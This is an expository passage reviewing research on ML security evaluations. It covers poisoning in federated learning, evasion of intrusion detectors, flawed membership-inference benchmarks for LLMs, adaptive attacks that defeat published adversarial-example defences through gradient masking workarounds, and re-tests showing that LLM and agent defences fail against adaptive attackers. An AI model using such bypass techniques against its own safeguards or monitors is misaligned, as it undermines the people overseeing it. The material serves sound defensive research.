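Plain averaging did as well as it did because the server rarely picked a compromised device. If a share M of all devices is compromised and the server picks n devices at random, the chance that a round includes at least one compromised device is:

1 − (1 − M)ⁿ

With M = 0.01% and n = 50, this is about 0.5%, so only two or three rounds out of 500 would include one. With M = 25%, almost every round would.

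This protection depends on n as well as M. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a production system may pick up to 5,000 devices per round. The chance of picking at least one compromised device then rises to 39%, even if only 0.01% of devices are compromised. Under plain averaging, one enormous update is enough to ruin the model. They also found that model poisoning did more damage when more devices were picked. Their accuracy measure can understate the damage, because it records the best accuracy reached at any point in training. A model that reached 80% and then collapsed would still score 80%. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that a large service could safely use plain averaging.

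They have much better evidence for a simple defence called norm bounding. The server sets a maximum length τ for updates, and shrinks any update u that exceeds it:

u → u × τ / ‖u‖

Here ‖u‖ is the length of the update. If m of the n updates come from compromised devices, they can contribute at most (m/n) × τ to the average, whatever they contain. One device in 50 can no longer ruin the model with an enormous update. At the proposed limits, every attack then reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. In most settings this was still true when 1% of devices were compromised, which would be a million devices for the service with 100 million users. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with model poisoning by 0.1% of devices, the drop in accuracy stayed below five points.

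Norm bounding takes little more computation than averaging. Some more elaborate defences compare every update with every other, which takes a lot of computation when there are thousands. Researchers had designed many of these defences for an attacker who controls a quarter or half of the devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues question whether real services need them, and their results support that doubt for attacks on overall accuracy. Other kinds of poisoning need less influence. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single attacker made a model trained with plain averaging misclassify one chosen example every time.

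### Is 0.01% a realistic limit?

Shejwalkar and colleagues took their limits from surveys of federated learning and from discussions among experts, including at a Google workshop. They do not cite a count of compromised devices in any working system. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which runs federated learning systems. Those two may have known things that outsiders could not, but Google also had an interest in its systems being found safe.

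They support the limits with an argument about cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and break into them, rent access to devices that someone else has already compromised, or sneak malicious code into a popular app. The attacker would then have to avoid detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the service's software. Buying the phones alone would cost:

20% of 100 million devices: 20,000,000 × $25 = $500 million

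0.01% of 100 million devices: 10,000 × $25 = $250,000

The first sum is a good reason to reject the older assumption. The second does not establish 0.01% as an upper limit, because someone with $2.5 million could buy ten times as many phones. Cost also limits the number of devices rather than their percentage, so the feasible share should be higher for a small service than for a large one. For a service with one million users, 0.01% is only 100 phones, which would cost $2,500.

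Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the service keeps out fake devices and accounts. They say a service that can't do this should fix the problem before using federated learning. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't show that services do keep fakes out. The researchers also dismiss model poisoning among groups of banks or hospitals without testing it, arguing that contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software.

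### Attacking yesterday's intrusion detector

Most evasion experiments assume that the model stays the same while the attacker studies it and prepares the attack. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, a draft first circulated in 2023, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested what happens if the operator retrains the model every day.

They used three standard methods of attack, all of which rely on the gradient, a calculation of how a small change in each input would affect the model's error. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method, changes an input x like this:

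x′ = x + ε × sign(∇J)

Here J is the model's error on x, ∇J is its gradient with respect to x, and ε is the size of the change. The method moves every feature by ε in whichever direction increases the error. The other two methods take several smaller steps and recalculate the gradient each time.

The experiment used a public dataset of network traffic from 2018, which is divided into days. On each new day, elShehaby and Matrawy combined the new traffic with that of the earlier days, drew a random sample and trained the detector on it. They left altered traffic out of the training data, so the detector never learned to recognise the attack. The attacker calculated gradients on the first day and used them on that day, one day later and two days later. These are the results for projected gradient descent, one of the methods that take several steps:

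| Detector | Measure | No attack | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Accuracy | 0.998 | 0.150 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| | Recall | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Simple neural network | Accuracy | 0.997 | 0.750 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| | Recall | 1.000 | 0.501 | 0.896 | 0.861 |
| Convolutional neural network | Accuracy | 0.997 | 0.584 | 0.930 | 0.971 |
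| | Recall | 1.000 | 0.920 | 0.969 | 0.982 |

With fresh gradients, the attack hid all the malicious traffic from the support vector machine, but a day later it hid none. The simple neural network recovered only partly and still missed 10% to 14% of the malicious traffic. The convolutional network's accuracy fell to 0.584 on the first day, but that figure overstates the attack's success, because the network still caught 92% of the malicious traffic. Most of its errors were false alarms, which occurred because the experiment also altered the harmless traffic. False alarms do little to help an intruder stay hidden.

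The complete recovery of the support vector machine is surprising. This detector adds up its features, each multiplied by a weight, and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. To hide malicious traffic, the attacker lowers every feature that has a positive weight and raises every feature that has a negative one. If the old weights are wⱼ and the retrained ones are vⱼ, the old attack changes the new total by:

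−ε × (v₁ × sign(w₁) + v₂ × sign(w₂) + …)

If most of the larger weights keep their signs, the total still falls and the attack should remain largely effective. So retraining must have changed the detector a great deal in one day, even though the training data still included earlier traffic. elShehaby and Matrawy say that retraining shifts the weights. The attacker's information might stay useful for longer against a detector that changes less from day to day.

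The replacement assumption has little direct support. elShehaby and Matrawy think it reasonable to expect intrusion detectors to retrain continually, but they don't report how many do so, or how often. They also assume that the attacker needs at least a day to prepare, but an attacker with continuing access to the model would not have to use old gradients. Retraining on live traffic may also let the attacker poison the training data, which this experiment did not include. The experiment does show that a success rate measured against a fixed model can fall sharply within a day, even though the attacker started with full knowledge of the model.

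### Changing packets instead of numbers

The attacker in that experiment was still unrealistically powerful, because it could directly edit the numbers that the detector uses, such as the length of a connection or the size of its largest packet. Real intruders can only change the traffic they send, from which the detector calculates those numbers.

This restricts them in several ways. Some features have only two possible values, and some depend on how the target replies. Others are linked, so an intruder can't make a connection longer while shortening all the gaps between its packets. The changed traffic must also still work, as with altered malware. Trial and error is difficult too, because a detector sends its alarms to the network's operators, not the intruder.

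elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed attacks published since 2022 and found three approaches that they considered potentially practical. The simplest adds between 1 and 100 random bytes to packets. This requires no knowledge of the detector, but the extra bytes may make the traffic *easier* to detect. Another watches for indirect signs of what the detector is doing, such as response times and processor load, which also vary for unrelated reasons. The third is a transfer attack from a substitute detector that the intruder trains on intercepted traffic. The published version of this approach gave the attacker half of the real detector's training data.

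The last example shows why calling an attacker "black-box" isn't enough. The attacker knew nothing about the detector's parameters but had half of its training traffic. Other attacks with the same label assume that the intruder knows which features the detector uses. In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's terms, neither attacker necessarily dominates the other, because half the training traffic may not reveal the choice of features, and a list of features doesn't reveal the traffic. elShehaby and Matrawy would not call an attack black-box if the attacker knows the features. Listing exactly what the attacker knows is more useful than arguing about the label, because an operator can then check which items a real intruder could get.

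### A strong attacker who attacks in a fixed way

elShehaby and Matrawy don't claim that intruders can never fool these detectors. They worry that research on impractical attacks leads people to build defences that are more expensive than real networks need. A second draft by the same two researchers, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), looks for a cheaper alternative. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested about 2,200 configurations of neural networks to see whether some designs resist gradient attacks without any added defence.

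The best design had one hidden layer, about 30 input features and ReLU, a function that turns negative values inside the network into zero. With the largest changes the researchers allowed, fewer than 30% of the attacks on it succeeded. They compared it with deeper networks that used all 123 features and had been trained on examples of attacks, a standard defence. More than half of the attacks on those networks succeeded, even on the versions with ReLU. We can't tell from this comparison whether training the small network on attacks would have made it safer still.

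The attacker in elShehaby and Matrawy's study had full access to the model and its features, though they describe such access as "highly unrealistic". They justify this with the usual worst-case argument, but an attacker with full access can still use it badly. All three attack methods in the study follow the gradient, and elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the success of ReLU to gradient masking. Where ReLU outputs zero, its gradient is also zero, which gives the attack no direction to follow.

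A change that fools the detector may still exist in such cases. The intruder could search for it without gradients, or use a transfer attack from a network with a smoother function. The attacker in the study had white-box access but was static, because its methods did not account for why the defence worked. The study may therefore overstate the protection, even though its attacker has more information than a real intruder would. It is stronger evidence that small networks hinder these three methods than that they resist every attacker with the same access.

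### How to infer membership without asking the model

In membership inference, the unrealistic assumption is often about the test data more than the attacker. In a sound test, researchers choose at random which records the model trains on. They can train many models, some with a particular record and some without it, and ask the attacker which models were trained on it. Or they can train one model on a random selection of records and ask the attacker which records were selected. Either way, the only systematic difference between members and non-members is whether the model trained on them.

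Few researchers can afford to train a large language model just for such a test, so from 2023 many instead assembled test sets for existing models. They chose text that the model had probably trained on, such as old Wikipedia articles, as members, and text from the same source that appeared after the model's training data ended as non-members. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere (and How to Fix It)*, found at least ten new attacks that researchers had tested on such data.

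A program can do very well on such a test without any contact with the language model. One of the test sets, WikiMIA, contains excerpts from Wikipedia articles about events before and after early 2023. Meeus and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the word counts of 80% of the excerpts, along with the correct answers. It learned that some words, especially years, were more common in one group than in the other. An excerpt that mentions 2023 is probably about a recent event, and every recent excerpt in this test is a non-member. The classifier could therefore infer membership from signs of the text's date, and it was nearly always right about the remaining 20%.

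The usual score for these attacks is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the non-members mention 2023 and none of the members do. A program that gives a low score to any excerpt with that number, and the same high score to all the others, ranks 60% of the pairs correctly and ties on the rest:

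AUC = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

A single word is enough to get a score that would look impressive in a paper. The full word-count classifier reached 0.99 on WikiMIA and 0.94 on BookMIA, a similar collection of book excerpts. The attacks published with these test sets had reached 0.74 and 0.88, even though they used a language model.

Those attacks may have benefited from the dates too. Many of them rely on the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the words of a text:

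loss = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here pₖ is the probability the model gave to the k-th word, given the words before it. A low loss suggests that the model was trained on the text. But a model also tends to predict text about events covered in its training data better than text about later events, even if it has memorised neither. An attack based on loss can therefore appear to detect membership when it is only separating old text from new.

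Removing the dates doesn't solve the problem. Meeus had co-written one of the first papers to use such a test set, made up of books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. That team had chosen members and non-members originally published in similar years. Word counts still separated them almost perfectly, because the library had changed the standard text it adds to each book. Without the first and last tenth of every book, the classifier still scored 0.89, partly because the library's more recent releases contained less old-fashioned formatting and fewer racial slurs.

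### Membership inference on a random split

These results show only that the tests could not establish whether the attacks worked. Meeus and colleagues therefore repeated the attacks on the Pile, a public collection of text with a randomly chosen part set aside. They attacked Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the rest. On text from six sources, the attacks scored between 0.47 and 0.54, close to guessing. The attacks included five recent methods whose developers had reported improvements on earlier ones.

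A random split has a different weakness. Text on the internet is often repeated, so parts of a non-member may also appear elsewhere in the training data. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in the non-member Wikipedia articles did. If researchers remove non-members with a lot of overlap, the remaining ones may be unusual. One strict clean-up created another shortcut, because word counts alone could then help separate members from non-members, scoring 0.86 on computer code and 0.73 on academic papers.

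Planted text avoids most of this. In an earlier experiment, researchers had generated unusual passages and inserted some of them into the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. When Meeus and colleagues tried the attacks on these passages, the strongest method overall scored 0.54 for passages that appeared 10 times in training, 0.62 for 100 times, and 0.70 for 1,000 times. So the model retained detectable traces of its training data, at least for unusual passages repeated very often. Few private documents appear a thousand times, and ordinary text may be harder to detect.

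The attacks on Pythia may also have been too weak. A stronger kind of attack trains many reference models, some with the text in question and some without, and compares the target with them. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested one of the strongest on models with up to one billion parameters, using reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens. The attack worked, although its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings and it used more computing power than most people have. Near-random scores for attacks that use less computing power therefore can't establish that a model leaks nothing.

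An average can also hide a serious leak. Suppose an attack identifies 1% of members with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. Its AUC would be:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505

The margin of error in the Pythia test was about 0.013, so this attack would have looked no better than guessing, even though the people in that 1% would have lost their privacy completely. Researchers can look for such cases by measuring how many members an attack identifies while wrongly labeling almost no non-members as members.

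Random assignment has the strongest justification of the replacement assumptions discussed here, because researchers can see that members and non-members should not differ in date without estimating what criminals can afford. For models whose makers did not set aside a random sample, Meeus and colleagues suggest comparing text from just before and just after the training data ended as a compromise. With academic papers from February and March 2023, the word-count classifier scored only 0.53, and the membership inference attacks again did little better than guessing. The method works less well for sources that seldom publish, and researchers need to know when the training data ended.

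### When one success is enough

Someone who accepts these results can still reply that a single well-funded attacker may do great harm by succeeding against an important target, even if a published success rate exaggerates how many people could carry out the attack.

Shejwalkar and colleagues answer part of this for federated learning. An attacker with thousands of compromised phones and a team of engineers could steal passwords or commit bank fraud instead. An insider at an app company who could reach a large share of the devices could probably also control the server, which would make the poisoning unnecessary. This argument is good for criminals who want money but weaker for a competitor who wants to make the model worse, which is the motive Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves give for the attack. Such an attacker might need only a few phones if the server uses plain averaging. Norm bounding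 makes the attacker's influence depend on the number of compromised devices, so damaging a large service would require a large and visible operation.

For an intrusion detector, the answer depends on what the intruder needs. The retrained neural network missed about one malicious connection in ten after a day. If the results for separate connections were independent, an intruder who made ten attempts would have a 65% chance of getting at least one past the detector:

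1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

But the ten attempts would also set off about nine alarms on average. That may not matter to an intruder who needs only brief access, but one who wants to stay in the network for months would probably be caught. The success rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the attack is harmless or whether it would achieve what the intruder wants.

A single successful attack could do serious damage, which is a good reason to protect valuable systems even against rare attackers. But that doesn't justify assuming that those attackers control a quarter of all phones, or make a membership test valid if a program can pass it by checking dates.

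## Defences re-tested by attackers who know them

The experiments on federated learning and membership inference removed advantages that earlier researchers had given the attacker. Other researchers have re-tested published defences against a stronger attacker. They keep the defence and the original paper's threat model, but replace a static or careless attacker with one who has studied how the defence works.

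Most of these re-tests concern image classifiers and adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a model misjudge them. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks have defeated more than 50 defences published at leading machine-learning conferences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) states the underlying problem as an informal theorem: for any attack, it is possible to build a defence that stops that attack but is still not robust.

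### How a defence can hide a weakness

The standard attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, as do the attacks on intrusion detectors described earlier. Gradient masking stops these attacks by making the gradient zero, wrong or different each time it is computed, but images that fool the model may still exist close to the original.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied a clear example, a defence named thermometer encoding. It converts each colour value in an image, a number between 0 and 1, into a row of ones and zeros before the classifier receives it. With ten levels:

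0.66 becomes 1111110000

0.69 becomes 1111110000

0.71 becomes 1111111000

A tiny change to a value of 0.66 leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero. At 0.7 the code jumps, and the gradient is undefined. The attack therefore has no usable gradient to follow. But an attacker can still change 0.69 to 0.71, which gives the classifier a different code.

The defence's developers saw the difficulty and designed an attack for the codes, but the classifier still got 50% of images right against it. Athalye and colleagues ran the real defence in the forward direction, but replaced the staircase with a gradual slope when they calculated gradients. The resulting directions were only roughly right, but good enough over many steps. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0% without changing any colour value by more than 0.031.

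The developers' own results showed that their white-box attack was weak. They had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which a model trains on adversarial examples with their correct labels. This version scored 80% against the white-box attack, but only 67% against adversarial images made for a different model. A white-box attacker could have used those same images, so the white-box attack should have lowered the score at least as much.

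Defences can also mask gradients by adding randomness, or by making the computation so long that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large. Sometimes the masking is accidental. Tramèr and colleagues found a defence whose code computed log(exp(y)), which mathematically equals y. On a computer, this extra step made the gradients unstable, and the defence failed once they removed the step.

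### Ten detectors, 2017

Some researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of trying to classify them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to take this approach. They used two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and tested each detector against three kinds of attacker. The first didn't know there was a detector, the second knew everything about it, and the third knew its type and training method but had neither its parameters nor the exact training data.

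Six of the ten detectors did much worse than expected even against the first attacker, who used a stronger attack than many of the original papers had. One of the six had caught 99% of simple attacks, but the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of the stronger ones and wrongly rejected 28% of ordinary images. They found this detector hard to train, so its developers might have produced a better version.

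No detector withstood the second attacker. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. Since the attacker nearly always succeeded, Carlini and Wagner measured robustness by how much the image had to change. If rⱼ is the change to pixel value j, the total is:

‖r‖ = √(r₁² + r₂² + … )

For instance, one detector caught 98.5% of attacks on MNIST when the attacker didn't know about it. An attacker who took the detector into account succeeded every time, and the average change to the image grew only from 2.05 to 2.26. The third attacker succeeded 98% of the time.

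Another detector had learned a peculiarity of the dataset, much as Drebin had learned to recognise app stores. The digits in MNIST are centred, so pixels near the border are almost always exactly zero, and typical attacks changed them slightly. CIFAR-10 has no such borders, and there the difference between clean and attacked images disappeared. An attacker who knew about it could leave the border pixels unchanged.

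The detector that was hardest to evade ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off, and rejected images on which the answers varied. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked it adaptively, it still caught 60% of the altered images. They worked out that their attack could not balance fooling the classifier with evading the detector, because the quantities involved differed too much in size. With a new formula, they succeeded 98% of the time. The changes to the photographs had to be about five times larger than without the detector, but people still couldn't see them. A researcher who stopped after the first attempt could have reported an adaptive, white-box test and still badly overstated the protection.

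*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested three combinations of defences with attacks designed for them and found that the combinations were not significantly harder to defeat than the individual defences.

Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because the developers didn't release their code even when asked. Mistakes in rebuilding them could have affected some results, but are unlikely to explain ten failures.

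### Nine defences from one conference, 2018

Athalye and colleagues then re-tested the defences in all nine papers accepted by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and they defeated six of those completely and one partly. The table shows four of the six.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack in the original paper | Accuracy in the re-test |
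|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the image from what is left after dropping pixels, or from clean patches | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards more typical ones | 46% | 9% |

The developers of random resizing had considered an attack that took more of the random choices into account, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues defeated the defence by averaging the gradient over a sample of the choices at each step. They defeated one defence, Defense-GAN, only partly, and it kept 55% accuracy on MNIST.

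The other two defences used forms of adversarial training. In the better-known version, the developers choose the network's parameters θ to minimise the average, over all training images x with correct labels y, of:

max loss(x + r, y; θ), where |rⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j

For each image, the training procedure searches for the allowed change that causes the largest error, then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce that error. In the re-test, the network classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when each pixel value could change by up to 0.031. That accuracy is modest, but Athalye and colleagues' attacks did not disprove the developers' claims.

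A defence that masks gradients can also weaken adversarial training. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained version of thermometer encoding, its accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, well below that of adversarial training alone. The model had trained on examples from an attack that didn't work properly, so it had never learned to resist an effective one.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests, 2020

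Developers responded to this criticism by adding adaptive tests. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defences with such tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To check whether these tests were good enough, they re-tested thirteen defences accepted at three leading conferences, twelve for images and one for audio. They substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, though not always to zero. The teams behind twelve of the defences checked the results and agreed with them.

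One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, masked gradients on purpose. In each layer of the network it keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes in the image make the output jump. Its developers had tested it with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with attacks transferred from another model. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, which smoothed out the jumps and revealed the overall slope. Their attack cut the accuracy of the strongest version, which included adversarial training, from the reported 50% to 0.16%.

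Other tests failed because the attack had the wrong objective. One defence gave each class of image its own detector and chose the class whose detector gave the highest score. Tramèr and colleagues thought its developers "seemed to have done everything right" and at first expected it to survive. The developers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the right class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3. If the attack raises both by 4, the scores become 9 and 7. The best wrong score has more than doubled, but the classifier still chooses the right class. Tramèr and colleagues instead tried to raise one wrong class's score above all the others, and repeated this for each wrong class. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

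Another defence was so random that it misclassified the same unaltered image on 5% to 10% of attempts. An attacker could get an error just by resubmitting the image. At a 5% error rate, twenty attempts give a 64% chance of at least one mistake.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks. AutoAttack, a program that runs a set of strong standard attacks, had already evaluated four of the thirteen defences. It succeeded only partly against two of them, which hand-designed attacks broke completely.

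Thirteen failures out of thirteen does not give a failure rate for the whole field, because the team picked defences that illustrated different ideas and skipped any that it expected to fail in the same way as one already chosen. However, it chose the defences before attacking them and reported every result.

### Small changes to images in 2025 and 2026

The accuracies in these re-tests are for image classifiers from 2017 to 2020 and don't describe current models, but the problem remains unsolved. *Position* (2025), subtitled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress", says that progress has been slow even on the "toy" problem of robustness to small changes, and that poor evaluations have often held it back. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in 2026.

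One response was to set up public leaderboards that test every defence with the same set of attacks, which makes scores easier to compare. The leaderboards excluded defences that were hard to evaluate because they used randomness or steps without a gradient. The attacks are fixed, so a high score doesn't show that a defence would withstand an attack designed for it.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) says that researchers have not tested attack algorithms as rigorously as they have developed them. An ineffective implementation of an attack would make a defence look more robust than it is, whereas the unrealistic attack experiments described earlier exaggerated the danger. The paper presents AttackBench, a benchmark that ranks attack implementations by how well they find a model's worst failures.

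### Rules for testing a defence

The re-tests led to detailed advice, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) collected much of it in a checklist that begins with a precise threat model. Like elShehaby and Matrawy, Athalye and colleagues prefer listing what the attacker knows to using a label such as "grey-box", and their list includes any randomness in the defence. To be testable, a claim also needs numbers, such as 90% accuracy against a white-box attacker who changes no value by more than 0.031.

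Athalye and colleagues also reject artificial limits on computing time, arguing that a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. This makes sense for an attacker with a copy of the model on their own computer. It applies less well to a limit on queries when each query costs money, as it does for the criminal who has to open new accounts at the app store.

The attack should come after the defence is complete, and should target the whole defence. If the developers then change the defence, they need a new attack, just as they need fresh test data after tuning a model. It also helps to try several attacks and count an image as correctly classified only if all of them fail on it. Suppose one attack succeeds on five images out of ten and another succeeds on the other five. Each alone leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every image, so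 the accuracy is actually 0%.

Many of the checks use the fact that a stronger attack should do at least as well as a weaker one. Any of these results would be suspicious:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't help the attacker.
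- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.

A working attack that can change an image without limit should always succeed, since it could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. If it fails, the evaluation is flawed. Passing such checks doesn't prove that a defence works. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning signs in the evaluation of a detector reported to catch 71.4% of attacks, but their own attack reduced this to 0%.

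Researchers should also report how a defence affects ordinary use. The checklist includes accuracy on ordinary images, and Carlini and Wagner call for reporting the detection rate when no more than 1% of ordinary images trigger a false alarm. The detector that caught 81% of attacks also rejected 28% of ordinary images. If one image in 1,000 were adversarial, a rate assumed here for illustration, only about one in 350 of its alarms would be correct. Some defences are also slow. A version of one of the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues studied took about a second of processor time per image.

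### Language models and agents

*Position* argues that, for language models, problems in adversarial machine learning have become less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. Problems with images are easier to define because researchers can state the permitted change as a formula and compare the model's answer with one correct label. Someone attacking a language model may write almost anything, and people can disagree about whether the answer is harmful. Two researchers who judge harm differently can report different success rates for the same attack on the same model.

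Re-tests may also become rarer. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* predicted that outsiders would break fewer defences for language models than they had for image classifiers. Large models are expensive to run and existing attacks on them are inefficient, so many researchers would lack the money or the incentive to re-test the defences. The paper recommends simpler goals that others can measure and reproduce.

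In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attackers who adapted to each defence got past most of a dozen published defences for language models. The original papers for many of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. So large re-tests of language-model defences are possible, though one example doesn't show that they will become routine.

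Agents, which can use tools and act over many steps, have more parts to attack and defend. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers published between 2021 and April 2026. Chu says most evaluations use a fixed attack, while real attackers watch how the agent behaves and adjust. Most also leave out the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate actions that the defence blocks or flags. Chu's example is a defence that stops 95% of attacks but has a 40% false-positive rate. An agent that attempted 1,000 legitimate actions a day would trigger the defence 400 times, and its owner would probably switch the defence off.

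Both complaints repeat what Carlini and Wagner wrote about image detectors in 2017, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence in the audits of security papers. Chu does not count the evaluations with either fault, and classified all the papers without a second reader. The survey also gives the number of defence papers as 18 in one place and 15 in another. The survey is reasonable evidence that the faults are common, but it does not establish how common they are.

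### Full knowledge and realistic estimates of harm

Re-tests usually give the attacker full knowledge of the defence, which critics of attack papers say real attackers seldom have. As with the malware detector, whether this is appropriate depends on what the defence is claimed to withstand. Every defence that Tramèr and colleagues attacked was claimed to work against a white-box attacker, so a white-box attack was the right test. Kerckhoffs's principle supports the same test for defences with weaker claims.

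The same experiments are a poor guide to how often people are harmed. Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen defences but did not believe that any working system depended on them, so the attacks may well have put no one at risk.

Suppose a detector lets through a share s₀ of attacks by people who don't know about it and a share s₁ of attacks by people who do. If a share k of attacks comes from people who know, the overall success rate is:

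k × s₁ + (1 − k) × s₀

The MNIST detector caught 98.5% of attacks by people who didn't know about it and none by people who did, so at most 1.5% of the uninformed attacks succeeded and all of the informed ones did. If 1% of attacks were informed, about 2.5% of all attacks would succeed. If half were informed, about 51% would succeed. A re-test measures how often informed attacks succeed, but no experiment on the model can measure what share of attacks are informed. That share depends on who the attackers are and what they have found out, and it changes because attackers share tools.

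A defence that fails against a fully informed attacker might still help against one who knows less. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) called this an open question for defences that had already failed white-box tests. Carlini and Wagner's experiment with their third attacker partly answers it for detectors, because that attacker succeeded up to 98% of the time without the parameters. But the attacker trained a substitute in the same way as the real detector, on data of the same kind and quality. Alecci and colleagues later criticised this kind of generous assumption. A real attacker with worse data might do less well, so the result is stronger evidence that hiding the parameters gives little protection than that most outsiders would succeed.

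Realism also depends on more than what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* asks researchers who justify a defence on security grounds to model a realistic adversary, and allows others to study the worst case within a stated set of changes. A defence that withstands an attacker who knows every parameter but can alter each pixel only slightly has passed one hard test, but Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of a real attacker bound by that limit.

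## Laboratory attacks tried on deployed systems

Researchers re-tested the image defences on their own computers, and Shejwalkar and colleagues only simulated a phone service of realistic size. Other researchers have tried published attacks on the Tor anonymity network, on cars sold in the United States and on Gmail. Some of the laboratory results held up and others didn't, and all of the tests still relied partly on laboratory conditions.

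### Guessing which page a Tor user opened

Tor hides which websites people visit by sending their encrypted traffic through three relays, which are computers run mostly by volunteers. The operator of the first relay, called the guard, can see the user's internet address but not the destination, while the operator of the last, called the exit relay, can see the destination but not the user's address. Encryption doesn't hide how much data flows in each direction, or when, and a page full of pictures produces a different pattern from a page of text. In website fingerprinting, an eavesdropper visits a list of pages many times, trains a classifier on the traffic patterns, and applies it to someone else's traffic. The user's internet provider or the guard's operator could do this.

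*A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (Juarez, Afroz and colleagues, 2014) describes how quickly the reported accuracy rose. The first attack on Tor identified 3% of visits in a closed world of 775 pages. A later team reached about 55% on the same data, another reached 50% with 20 pages, and by 2014 two teams had reported more than 90% with 100 pages. The rise from 3% to 55% came from a better classifier, so we can't tell from these figures how accuracy depends on the number of pages.

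Juarez and colleagues objected that the experiments gave the eavesdropper unrealistic advantages. The simulated user opened one page at a time, ran nothing else over Tor, and used the same browser version as the eavesdropper. The eavesdropper also knew where each page load began and ended. Real pages vary more than the experiments allowed. The English version of ask.com produced about five times as much traffic as the German one, and Google's home page changed size when it carried a Valentine's Day drawing. In records of 80 people paid to do office work online, only about 6% of the addresses were front pages of the 10,000 most popular sites.

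Juarez and colleagues measured the effect of such differences by training a classifier under one set of conditions, then changing one condition at a time and retesting it. Browsing habits, the user's location and the version of Tor's browser all mattered, and some changes reduced accuracy by up to 70%. They also tested the attack in an open world of 35,000 pages, where the user could visit pages that the eavesdropper wasn't monitoring. False alarms became a serious problem because few visits were to monitored pages. An extra checking step removed more than 63% of them, but Juarez and colleagues did not consider the problem solved.

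An eavesdropper who watches one person can copy the victim's browser settings and location, and so keeps some of the laboratory's advantages. But an eavesdropper who watches everybody has to use one classifier for many different users.

### Real Tor traffic gives two answers

Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso published the first large-scale test of website fingerprinting with traffic from real Tor users in 2022. They trained a classifier at an exit relay and tested it at a guard, according to *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang, 2026). Accuracy was much lower than in the laboratory, and the attack was effective only against a small set of monitored sites.

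A calculation with invented numbers shows why a longer list makes the task harder. Suppose that each wrong site on the list has a 1% chance of resembling a visit more closely than the right one does, and that these chances are independent. With k sites on the list, the probability of a correct guess is:

0.99^(k − 1)

This gives 96% for 5 sites, 79% for 25 and 37% for 100. The chances for real sites aren't independent, so real accuracy may fall faster or more slowly.

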